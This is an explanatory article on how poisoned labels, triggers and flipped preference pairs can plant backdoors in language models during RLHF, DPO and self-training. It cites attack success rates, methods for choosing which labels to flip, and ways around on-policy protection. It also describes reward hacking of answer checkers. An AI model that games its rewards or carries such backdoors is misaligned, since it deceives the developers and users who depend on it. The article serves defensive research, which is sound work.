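# Self-generated training data as an attack surface: how models trained on their own labeled outputs can be steered

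## How models are trained on their own outputs, and who can influence them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text that people wrote. Developers then adapt the model for use during a later stage called post-training. Much of the text in that stage now comes from language models, often from the model being trained. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a hired annotator, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a program that compares an answer with the known solution, a second model, or the same model given different instructions. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment at one to ten dollars or more and that of a model's judgment at under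 a cent, which partly explains the shift.

Poisoning means corrupting part of a model's training data, or the labels on it, to change the trained model. In the most familiar form, the attacker writes bad examples and gets them into the training set. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a word or phrase, so that ordinary testing misses it. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. When a model writes its own training text, an outsider usually can't use the most direct method, supplying that text. The outsider can still target the prompts, the labels and, in methods that use one, the teacher model.

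### From prompt to weight update

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model, is a well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained, mostly on prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's web interface. For each prompt, the model generated several responses, and one of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine of them. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score new responses. Training then continued without the contractors. For each of 31,000 customer prompts, the model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO changed the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

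The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt; π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A *rollout* is a response sampled from the policy during training. A *label* is any judgment attached to a response, such as a preference, a thumbs-up, a pass or fail, a score, or a teacher's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training is *on-policy* when the current or a very recent version of the model wrote the responses, and *off-policy* when people, another model or a much older version wrote them. *Preference learning* makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, and it can use on-policy or off-policy responses.

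The difference between online and offline training is a matter of degree. Training is "online" if the copy of the model that writes the responses is refreshed after every weight update, and "offline" if it is never refreshed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. On a set of 500 math problems, the model scored 53.7% after offline training and 58.7% after online training, and it did just as well (58.9%) with a refresh every 100 updates. On open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate was 53.2% after offline training and 83.1% after online training. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to security to generate fresh responses.

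### Who supplies what

DPO is one of several methods that fit this loop. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) has a model attempt problems, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. Majority-vote self-training uses no answer key and treats the most common answer among the model's samples as correct. A label that a model produces for its own output is called a *pseudo-label*. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticize, revise and compare its own responses. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own rollouts while a teacher model scores every token.

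| Method | Source of the prompt | Writer of the response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with a reward model | Customers, hired writers | The policy or a recent version | Annotators, then a reward model that imitates them |
| Offline DPO | Whoever compiles the dataset | The starting model, other models or people | Annotators or a model, before training |
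| Online DPO | Developer's prompt set | The policy, two responses per prompt | A model acting as annotator, or a reward model |
| User-feedback training | The user | The deployed model | The same user |
| STaR | Problem dataset | The model at the start of each round | Answer key |
| Reinforcement learning with answer checkers | Problem dataset | The policy | A program with an answer key or tests |
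| Majority-vote self-training | Problem dataset without answers | The policy | The policy's own most common answer |
| Constitutional AI | Developer, including prompts meant to provoke bad replies | The model, including its revisions | A model applying written principles |
| On-policy distillation | Developer's prompt set | The student | The teacher, token by token |

Offline DPO is the one method here that readily admits text from outsiders. In the original method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the starting model writes both responses and people choose between them. But the paper notes that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets, and whoever publishes such a dataset controls its prompts, responses and labels. Online DPO does not give outsiders this control. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and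 Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the current model generates two responses at each step and a language model picks the better one.

Among the on-policy methods, user-feedback training gives outsiders the most influence. In the attack described in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the response. This setting is realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive a "Love" reaction from users in production. Training against it raised the rate of such reactions by 28% in live tests, and the paper describes the signal as "occasionally adversarial". InstructGPT's customers had less influence because they supplied prompts but no labels, and Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts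 from any one user ID.

To steer STaR or reinforcement learning with automated checkers, an attacker would need to tamper with the answer key or the test suite. Majority voting uses no outside labels, so the attacker would have to influence which problems the model is given. In distillation, the main target is the teacher model, since it labels all the data.

### Attacks and honest mistakes

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, though some of their disagreements were no doubt matters of taste. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the field that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. The difference matters because noise partly cancels out, while a bias pushes in the same direction at every step.

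Answer checkers make biased errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the technical name for training with checkers.) If the model produces more of these errors that the checker accepts, its average reward can rise while its performance on the real task falls, which is called reward hacking. The paper also proves that the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting accepted errors, and that no controller using only this record can guarantee fewer of them while preserving the correct responses.

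A false "pass" on a given response has the same effect on the weights whether it comes from a careless test or a bribed annotator. An attacker can also target the effect by choosing prompts, repeating them, and adding a trigger that keeps the behavior hidden. A test suite that always misses the same case closely resembles such an attack, even though nobody planned it, and the same mathematics applies to both.

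### The mathematics of a label

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly relies on the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights θ so that the average reward J rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here A is the advantage, the reward for response y minus the average reward for that prompt. Training samples a response, compares its reward with the average, and makes the response more or less likely in proportion to the difference. The average is taken over responses the policy itself produces, so training doesn't directly change the probability of a response that is never sampled.

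Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting distribution. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not. The best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

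That formula shows that the penalty limits where training can end up, but very little when β is small. Suppose a response starts at probability 0.001 and corrupted rewards score it 1 higher than every other response. Its probability at the optimum is about 0.7% with β = 0.5 and about 96% with β = 0.1.

DPO reaches the same optimum, under its assumptions about how preferences arise, without a reward model. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the policy now gives response y, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it; it records how many times likelier the response has become since the start. For a prompt with preferred response y<sub>w</sub> and rejected response y<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

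$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the strength of each update is β times a weight that is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. At the start the policy equals the reference, the weight is one half, and the strength is β/2.

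### Two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a target that the attacker wants and an ordinary one, and the labels give the target a higher reward. The model produces the target with probability p and the ordinary response with probability 1 − p. Each response has a logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability.

Under the policy gradient, the policy draws the target with probability p. Its advantage is then (1 − p) times the reward gap, and the effect of the update on the target's logit carries another factor of (1 − p). With probability 1 − p the policy draws the ordinary response instead. That response scores below average, and pushing it down raises the target's logit by p² times the gap. The expected push is the sum:

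p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), times the reward gap.

In offline DPO, if the dataset contains the pair with the target marked as preferred, the first push on the target's logit is β/2, regardless of p. Online DPO uses the same loss but must first sample the pair. Two independent samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and identical responses produce no update, so the expected push is 2p(1 − p) × β/2, or βp(1 − p). The table below gives the values for a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. The units differ between methods, so values can be compared only within a column.

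| Probability p of the target | Policy gradient | Online DPO | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | about 0.01 | about 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | about 0.001 | about 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The offline push also weakens slowly, falling only from 0.05 to about 0.033 as the target climbs from 0.001 to 0.5. Under the policy gradient with a constant step size, that climb takes roughly 75 times as many steps as the climb from 0.1 to 0.5.

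The example illustrates a general theorem. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks toward zero when rewards barely vary across the model's own samples, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. With two responses, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between their rewards. The theorem extends to PPO but not to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given responses. The effect also appears in ordinary training runs, where Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half the math problems in each batch because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

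### Where the protection comes from

Online and offline DPO use the same loss, but only the online version slows down for rare targets, so the protection comes from the sampling. An offline dataset can also have this protection if the starting model wrote the pairs, because the factor 2p(1 − p) applied when the developers collected them. The protection disappears when an outsider can write the target response into a pair.

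Experiments on forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, support the same conclusion. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on science questions with four objectives. Two sampled from the policy: GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares responses within a group, and a simpler version that learned only from the policy's correct answers. The other two used outside text, one with wrong answers as negative examples and one without. The on-policy objectives reached the same accuracy but stayed much closer to the starting model, and negative examples made little difference. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that removing the KL penalty changed little in most of their settings. Fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start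 of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Neither team tested an attack, but it is a fairly direct inference that the same mechanism would limit the effect of a hostile label, since in both cases the update reweights responses that the policy already gives.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the function that produces a model's probabilities normally gives every possible response some chance. A practical definition of a policy's *support* is therefore the set of responses it produces often enough to be sampled in training. A response with probability s has a 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n independent samples. For s = 0.001, that chance is 0.8% with eight samples and 63% with a thousand.

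Support seems to grow slowly. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkers, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. In their six main comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. After training, one model could solve 48 new questions but could no longer solve 175 others. These were correct answers to hard problems, and a model may come to produce a false claim or a line of insecure code much more easily. The two-response example also omits that a real network shares its weights across all responses, so reinforcing one can make a related one more likely even if it was never sampled.

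Once the target appears regularly in the model's outputs, on-policy training stops helping the defender. In the example, the push grows 250-fold as p rises from 0.001 to 0.5. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified class of models, each round of on-policy DPO makes the next round's samples more informative if the batches are large enough. The number of labels needed to get within ε of the goal grows with ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner restricted to pairs from the starting model. The proof assumes honest labels, but it doesn't depend on the goal being a good one.

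### Two ways around it

An attacker can try to raise p through *elicitation*, which means writing a prompt that makes an otherwise rare response likely. Developers also do this for good reasons. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed solved examples in front of half the training prompts at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. Before training, a small Qwen model sorted word lists correctly 1.3% of the time without examples and 8.7% with them. The behavior persisted once the examples were gone, and the trained model reached 75.7% without them, compared with 53.3% for ordinary GRPO. With a different training algorithm, results got worse on two of five tasks.

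Hillel and colleagues apply the same logic to an attack. Their prompts resemble the one the attacker cares about and make the model about equally likely to give the unwanted response or a benign one. If p is the probability of the unwanted response, p(1 − p) is largest at even odds. A prompt that always produced the unwanted response would leave little to reinforce.

Earlier training can also raise p. Razin and colleagues found that, for some datasets, reinforcement learning after brief supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. This suggests that someone who can place a small amount of text in an earlier, off-policy stage may be able to make later labels more effective.

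The protection also fails when a label carries information about responses that the policy did not sample. A thumbs-up rates only one response, but a teacher model in distillation can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens the student would almost never choose. How strongly the teacher can influence those tokens depends on the loss. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001 while a compromised teacher gives it 0.9. With a cross-entropy loss against the teacher's probabilities, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of about 0.9. With the reverse KL loss, which is usual in on-policy distillation, the magnitude is only about 0.009, because this loss weights the disagreement by the student's own probabilities.

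On-policy self-distillation, a recent technique, combines elicitation with this richer kind of label. Lambert describes the teacher as the same model with a hint added to its context. For Composer 2.5, a model from the software company Cursor, a judge checks the rollouts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then trains toward its own hinted continuation until it no longer needs the hint. Anyone who could write the hints would have far more influence over the model than a user who can only give a thumbs-up.

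## Mislabeled preference pairs, and whether it matters who wrote the responses

In a pipeline that Anthropic described in 2022, the same annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two model responses. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested what a dishonest annotator could do in that job. Their attacker writes a harmful request, puts a secret word at the end and marks the more harmful response as the better one. If the model learns the pattern, it gives harmful answers to any request with the secret word and behaves normally otherwise.

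To simulate the attack, the researchers took Anthropic's public dataset of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, added the secret word to a random share of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs. The attacker changes prompts and labels but writes none of the responses. The researchers then trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters in the usual order: supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, training a reward model on the comparisons, and PPO against that reward model.

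The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 conversations, cut its accuracy on prompts with the secret word from about 75% to 44%, where accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the harmless response got the higher score. Accuracy on prompts without the word barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the attack. The language model was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was used in all the PPO runs.

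| Share of data poisoned | Reward-model accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor after one pass of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

### Why PPO filtered out small doses

Part of the explanation is that a reward model with 42% accuracy is closer to guessing at random than to consistently preferring the wrong response. At 1% poison, the harmful response won about 58% of the comparisons, a margin of about 15 percentage points. At 5%, the margin was 44 points. If every comparison counted equally, the push toward harmful answers would be almost three times as strong at 5% as at 1%. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model's scores became more lopsided as the poisoning rate rose.

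The attacker also loses control of the responses and the labels once PPO begins. The policy has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt on its own before the reward model can reward it. A model that has just learned to give harmless answers rarely does this, and PPO reinforces rare responses only weakly, as in the two-response example.

Finally, few prompts contain the trigger. At 1% poison, one pass through the data includes about 425 prompts with the trigger and more than 42,000 without it, on which the reward model still favors harmless answers. Updates from both groups change the same weights.

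The experiment can't fully separate these causes, because a higher poisoning rate both strengthens the reward model's error and adds triggered prompts. Two passes of PPO at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. But the reward model was less corrupted at 3%, which could also explain the result.

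The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts during PPO. Otherwise the trigger would never appear in a rollout, so the policy would never receive a reward for how it responds to the trigger. The backdoor would then have to spread from the reward model to the policy with no direct training signal, which seems unlikely. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline did reuse the annotators' prompts.

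PPO, the on-policy stage, suppressed small attacks but made large ones more general. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not extend to new prompts and topics, but it did after PPO.

### Whether DPO is easier to poison

PPO trains on the model's own rollouts and offline DPO doesn't, so comparing them looks like a test of whether on-policy sampling protects a model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO with the same dataset and the same kind of trigger. They reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

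Most of that gap comes from how they selected the pairs. They trained a clean copy of the target model with DPO, measured how strongly it favored the preferred response in each pair, and then flipped the labels on the pairs where that preference was strongest. A hired annotator could hardly do this, since it requires the model, the full dataset and a training run. The best pairs to flip for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. The next table shows GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama 2's responses were, from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

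| Poisoned pairs | After two passes | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Selection helps, but the headline figure depends on five passes through the data. After two passes, the selected 0.5% had almost no effect. On Mistral and Gemma, even after five passes, it had only about half the effect of a randomly chosen 4%, as measured by a clean reward model.

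Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random label flips, and estimated that both fail when 4% to 5% of the data is poisoned. But their direct comparison used 10% poisoned data, well above the level at which PPO fails, so they could easily have missed a difference at lower levels.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found such a difference in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They flipped random pairs from the same Anthropic dataset and trained Llama and Qwen models with either DPO or PPO. When they poisoned only the DPO data of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it complied with 92.8% of harmful test requests containing the trigger at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and with all of them at 2%. When they poisoned only the comparisons used for PPO, the attack's success rate stayed near zero even at 5%. The paper is inconsistent about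 which model the PPO result describes. A caption names the same small Qwen model, which they elsewhere describe as entirely resistant to the PPO attack, so larger models might be less resistant.

This is the best evidence that PPO withstands random label flips better than offline DPO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. PPO also has a separate reward model between the labels and the policy, a different loss, and its own settings for step size and KL penalty. Any of these could weaken an attack.

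### What else changes the dose

Other details of an experiment can matter as much as the choice between PPO and DPO. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned offline preference data for 22 models. In one attack, the attacker rewrites preferred responses to mention a chosen company or political topic when the trigger is present. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average increase in such mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for one Yi model to about 82 points for a Qwen model. Larger models were not reliably safer. For one Llama model and one company, changing only the trigger moved the increase from 5 to 97 points. Trigger phrases that fit badly with the surrounding text generally worked best.

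That last result complicates the comparison between the two PPO studies. Rando and Tramèr's trigger was an odd word at the end of a prompt, while Sanderson and colleagues deliberately used an ordinary sentence. The ordinary sentence may be harder to learn, which could help explain why 5% poison succeeded in the first study and failed in the second.

The choice of loss had a smaller effect. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each of five offline losses and measured how far the trigger lowered the quality of its responses. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the drop was 30.0 points with DPO, between 27.6 and 28.6 with three alternatives, and 22.7 with IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. The model learned from the same fixed pairs each time, and none of the losses stopped the attack.

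Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the share of poisoned data. Their fitted line for one Llama model and one company gives mention rates of 0.3%, 4% and 79% when 1%, 3% and 5% of the data is poisoned. If only a few doses were tested, this could look like a threshold between 3% and 5%. This model learned entirely from offline data, so the sudden appearance of a backdoor at 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment isn't by itself evidence of on-policy filtering.

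### Why a trigger makes so few labels enough

Suppose honest annotators prefer response A to response B, and an attacker flips a share q of their labels. At the start of DPO every pair pushes with strength β/2. Honest pairs push toward A and flipped pairs push toward B, so the average push toward A is

$$(1-q)\frac{\beta}{2}-q\frac{\beta}{2}=(1-2q)\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

If q is 5%, the push keeps 90% of its strength. It reverses only when the attacker flips more than half the labels. With a trigger, the attacker can flip every label on prompts that contain it and leave the rest alone. Among those prompts q is 100%, even if they make up only 1% of the dataset. The attack then depends on whether the model learns to treat those prompts differently from the rest.

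Pathmanathan and colleagues' results fit this calculation. When they flipped labels without adding a trigger, they had to flip 25% of the data, even with carefully selected pairs, to match the effect of flipping a random half. The same calculation applies to honest mistakes. If annotators consistently misjudge one recognizable kind of prompt, the model can learn the wrong preference for those prompts while doing well on all others.

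### Choosing flips in advance

An attacker who knows a fixed dataset can calculate which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked this out for a simplified version of DPO, in which the score of each response is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let z be β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log ρ, and let the label o be +1 or −1 depending on which response the annotator preferred. The loss for one pair is −log σ(oz). Its gradient is −oσ(−oz)∇z with the original label and oσ(oz)∇z with the flipped one. Since σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to one, the difference is

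$$o\,\sigma(oz)\,\nabla z+o\,\sigma(-oz)\,\nabla z=o\,\nabla z.$$

In the simplified model, ∇z is β times the difference between the two responses' features, and stays constant during training. Each flipped label therefore adds a fixed, known vector to the gradient. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to the change that makes the target policy optimal.

Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but the lengths of the vectors give a lower limit on its size. If g is the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target, and every response's feature vector has length at most one, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. A small β does not necessarily protect the model, because g also depends on β. In experiments on Llama 2, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made poisoning more effective, since it let the model move further from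 its starting point.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons taken from Reddit votes. They built the attacker's target from seven known label flips, and both methods recovered all seven. After retraining, the policy was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the policy trained on honest labels. This design guaranteed that a solution existed, and the seven flips made up 14% of the labels. The test therefore shows that the calculation works, but it gives little evidence of what share of labels an attacker would need to flip to steer a full language model.

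Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that attackers who add new pairs must also add more of them in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This supports the usual practice of reporting the amount of poisoned data as a percentage.

This kind of planning relies on a fixed dataset. In online DPO, an attacker would have to predict the model's future responses or choose labels as the responses arrive. On-policy training should therefore remove much of the advantage of selection, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested.

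### Making the response likely first

On-policy training offers less protection if an earlier stage has made the target response likely. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by also poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data, where the attacker could replace a refusal with harmful text. Their percentages for this stage are based on the 4,500 refusal examples, not the full set of 24,500 training examples.

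Poisoning 2% of the refusals gave an attack success rate above 90% right after fine-tuning. Preference training on correctly labeled pairs, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to near zero. The backdoor seemed to be gone, but poisoned preference labels could bring it back. In the PPO pipeline, the attack succeeded on the larger models when the fine-tuning poison was combined with 5% poison in the reward model's data, but neither achieved much alone.

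With DPO, the effects of the two attacks added up instead. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate on the small Qwen model, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. Shifting more of the poison to the earlier stage, with 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, gave only 60.8%.

This contrast matches the two-response example, in which the policy gradient requires both a reward gap and a target that the model sometimes produces. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the target more likely, and a poisoned reward model creates the reward gap. Offline DPO doesn't need to sample the target, so its labels can have an effect even if fine-tuning wasn't poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues describe the two patterns but do not derive them, and the link to the policy gradient is an inference.

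In the experiments behind their 5% figure, Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, although they report that the attack works without this step. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that poisoning labels alone may require a higher rate, at least with some models and triggers.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found similar conditions in a different on-policy method. The attacker wants a model to mention a company or a political topic favorably or unfavorably, and adds comparisons to a public preference dataset, with preferred responses written by another language model. The developer uses the dataset for supervised fine-tuning and to train a reward model. The fine-tuned model then writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer trains the model on the selected responses.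 The researchers repeated this sampling, selection and training for three rounds.

The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, topic and tone, meaning that the mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of responses. On the second dataset, favorable mentions of each of the six topics ended up in at least 95% of the model's top-ranked responses. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce.

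The attack worked every time the fine-tuned model already produced the attacker's desired mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. Sampling 32 responses per prompt helps explain why such a low rate can be enough. If each sample had a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, whatever the prompt, at least one of the 32 would contain it 82% of the time. At a 0.1% chance per sample, this would fall to 3%. The reward model also had to be corrupted. In all but one of the successful attacks, it preferred the attacker's responses to good ordinary ones at least 82.8% of the time.

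Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a target that the clean language model already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. They did not test this, but they did use a clean reward model to select among the poisoned language model's responses. It rarely selected one with the target until most of the samples contained it. Results for the same samples therefore depended on which reward model was used.

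The order of the stages also matters. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, it largely removed the backdoor, and the corrupted PPO rewards could not restore it. A backdoor planted during the DPO stage persisted through PPO. An attacker may therefore gain more from poisoning an offline stage late in training than an earlier one that is followed by clean preference training.

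### The same loss with different writers

A fairer test of whether it matters who wrote the responses would keep the loss fixed and change only the text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) came close to this, although they studied safety training without an attacker. They trained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with offline DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed the source of the responses. In one version, each model wrote all its own responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the responses came from a pool of models, or GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one.

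They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on each trained model and had GPT-4o rate the responses for harm. The table shows the share that received the worst rating.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 29% | 14% |
| Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Responses from six similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 40% | 28% |
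| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |

The striking result in the last row comes from pairs labeled by who wrote each response. GPT-4o's response always won, and nobody judged whether it was safer. The first three rows offer a better comparison because a reward model chose the winner every time. Self-written pairs still did best on average, by 8 to 14 points, though the gap was only two or three points for some models.

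The result also depends on the measure of safety. On a cruder, keyword-based test, models trained on their own responses failed 54% of the time on average, compared with 36% for models trained on responses from all 11 models. The self-trained models may have given safe answers without the standard wording of a refusal, but the reversal makes the size of their advantage uncertain. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning were nearly the same regardless of which models wrote the training responses.

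Wang and colleagues attribute the safety gap to how easily the model can tell the two responses in a pair apart. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. During DPO, the loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model had learned to recognize a writing style. The responses in self-written pairs overlapped much more, and the loss on those pairs fell gradually. The safest models came from data with moderate separation, possibly because pairs that are too similar carry little information about safety.

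The researchers could not find the feature responsible. They started with pairs in which a human-approved response was preferred over the model's own, then matched the average length of the preferred and rejected responses, removed formatting quirks, and kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Jailbreak success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively.

The DPO loss allows this kind of shortcut because it can fall even if the model never starts writing anything like the preferred response. If training raises the preferred response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ and leaves the rejected one's unchanged, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.10, but the model will still almost never write the preferred response. The loss can also fall because the rejected response becomes less likely.

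Offline training limits what an attacker gains from mislabeling pairs. A false label on someone else's text has a strong effect on training from the first step, but the model may learn to rank the responses the attacker's way without producing the one the attacker wants. A label on a rollout applies to text the model has just written, so changing that text's probability affects behavior more directly. However, an attacker who can write the responses can put the same easily recognized feature in the preferred response of every poisoned pair. When the model writes them, the attacker can only use features that already vary between its samples.

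Having a model rewrite the training data does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider developers who train on outside data because it raises their benchmark scores. The attacker poisons 2% to 10% of this data while ensuring that it still raises the scores. In some versions, a language model generated new training examples from the poisoned ones, and a filter removed any that were too similar to the benchmark. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

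### Coverage

The theoretical case for on-policy DPO concerns *coverage*, or how well the training data represent the responses the ideal policy would give. One measure of coverage is the ideal policy's probability for a response divided by the probability under the policy that generated the data. A large ratio means the training data contain too few of the responses the model needs to learn.

Suppose the ideal policy gives some response 90% of the time and the starting model gives it 1% of the time. The ratio is 90, and only about 2% of pairs sampled from the starting model compare that response with an alternative. A learner would need around 5,000 pairs to get 100 useful comparisons. If training raises the response's probability to 30% and the developer samples again, the ratio drops to 3, and about 240 new pairs are enough. An offline learner limited to the starting model's pairs never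 gets this improvement. Kim and colleagues' theorem describes this advantage of resampling.

Better coverage also makes corrupted labels more effective. In the successful *Best-of-Venom* attacks, the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over the rounds, which gave the reward model more of them to select. The same feedback can make on-policy training a poor choice when the labels are weak, because an error that persistently favors one kind of response changes what the model writes next. In an offline dataset, the same error applies only to a fixed set of pairs.

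None of these studies poisons online and offline DPO in the same way, so the central comparison is untested. A direct test would use the same starting model, prompts and corrupted judge for both. The judge would label pairs written by the starting model in the offline version, and pairs written by the current model in the online version. Both versions would start with the same chance of sampling the target. The two-response example suggests that they would learn it at about the same speed at first, and that the online version would then pull ahead as the target became more common. If the offline attacker could also write the responses, the offline attack would have the early advantage.

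## A user who rates answers in order to change the model

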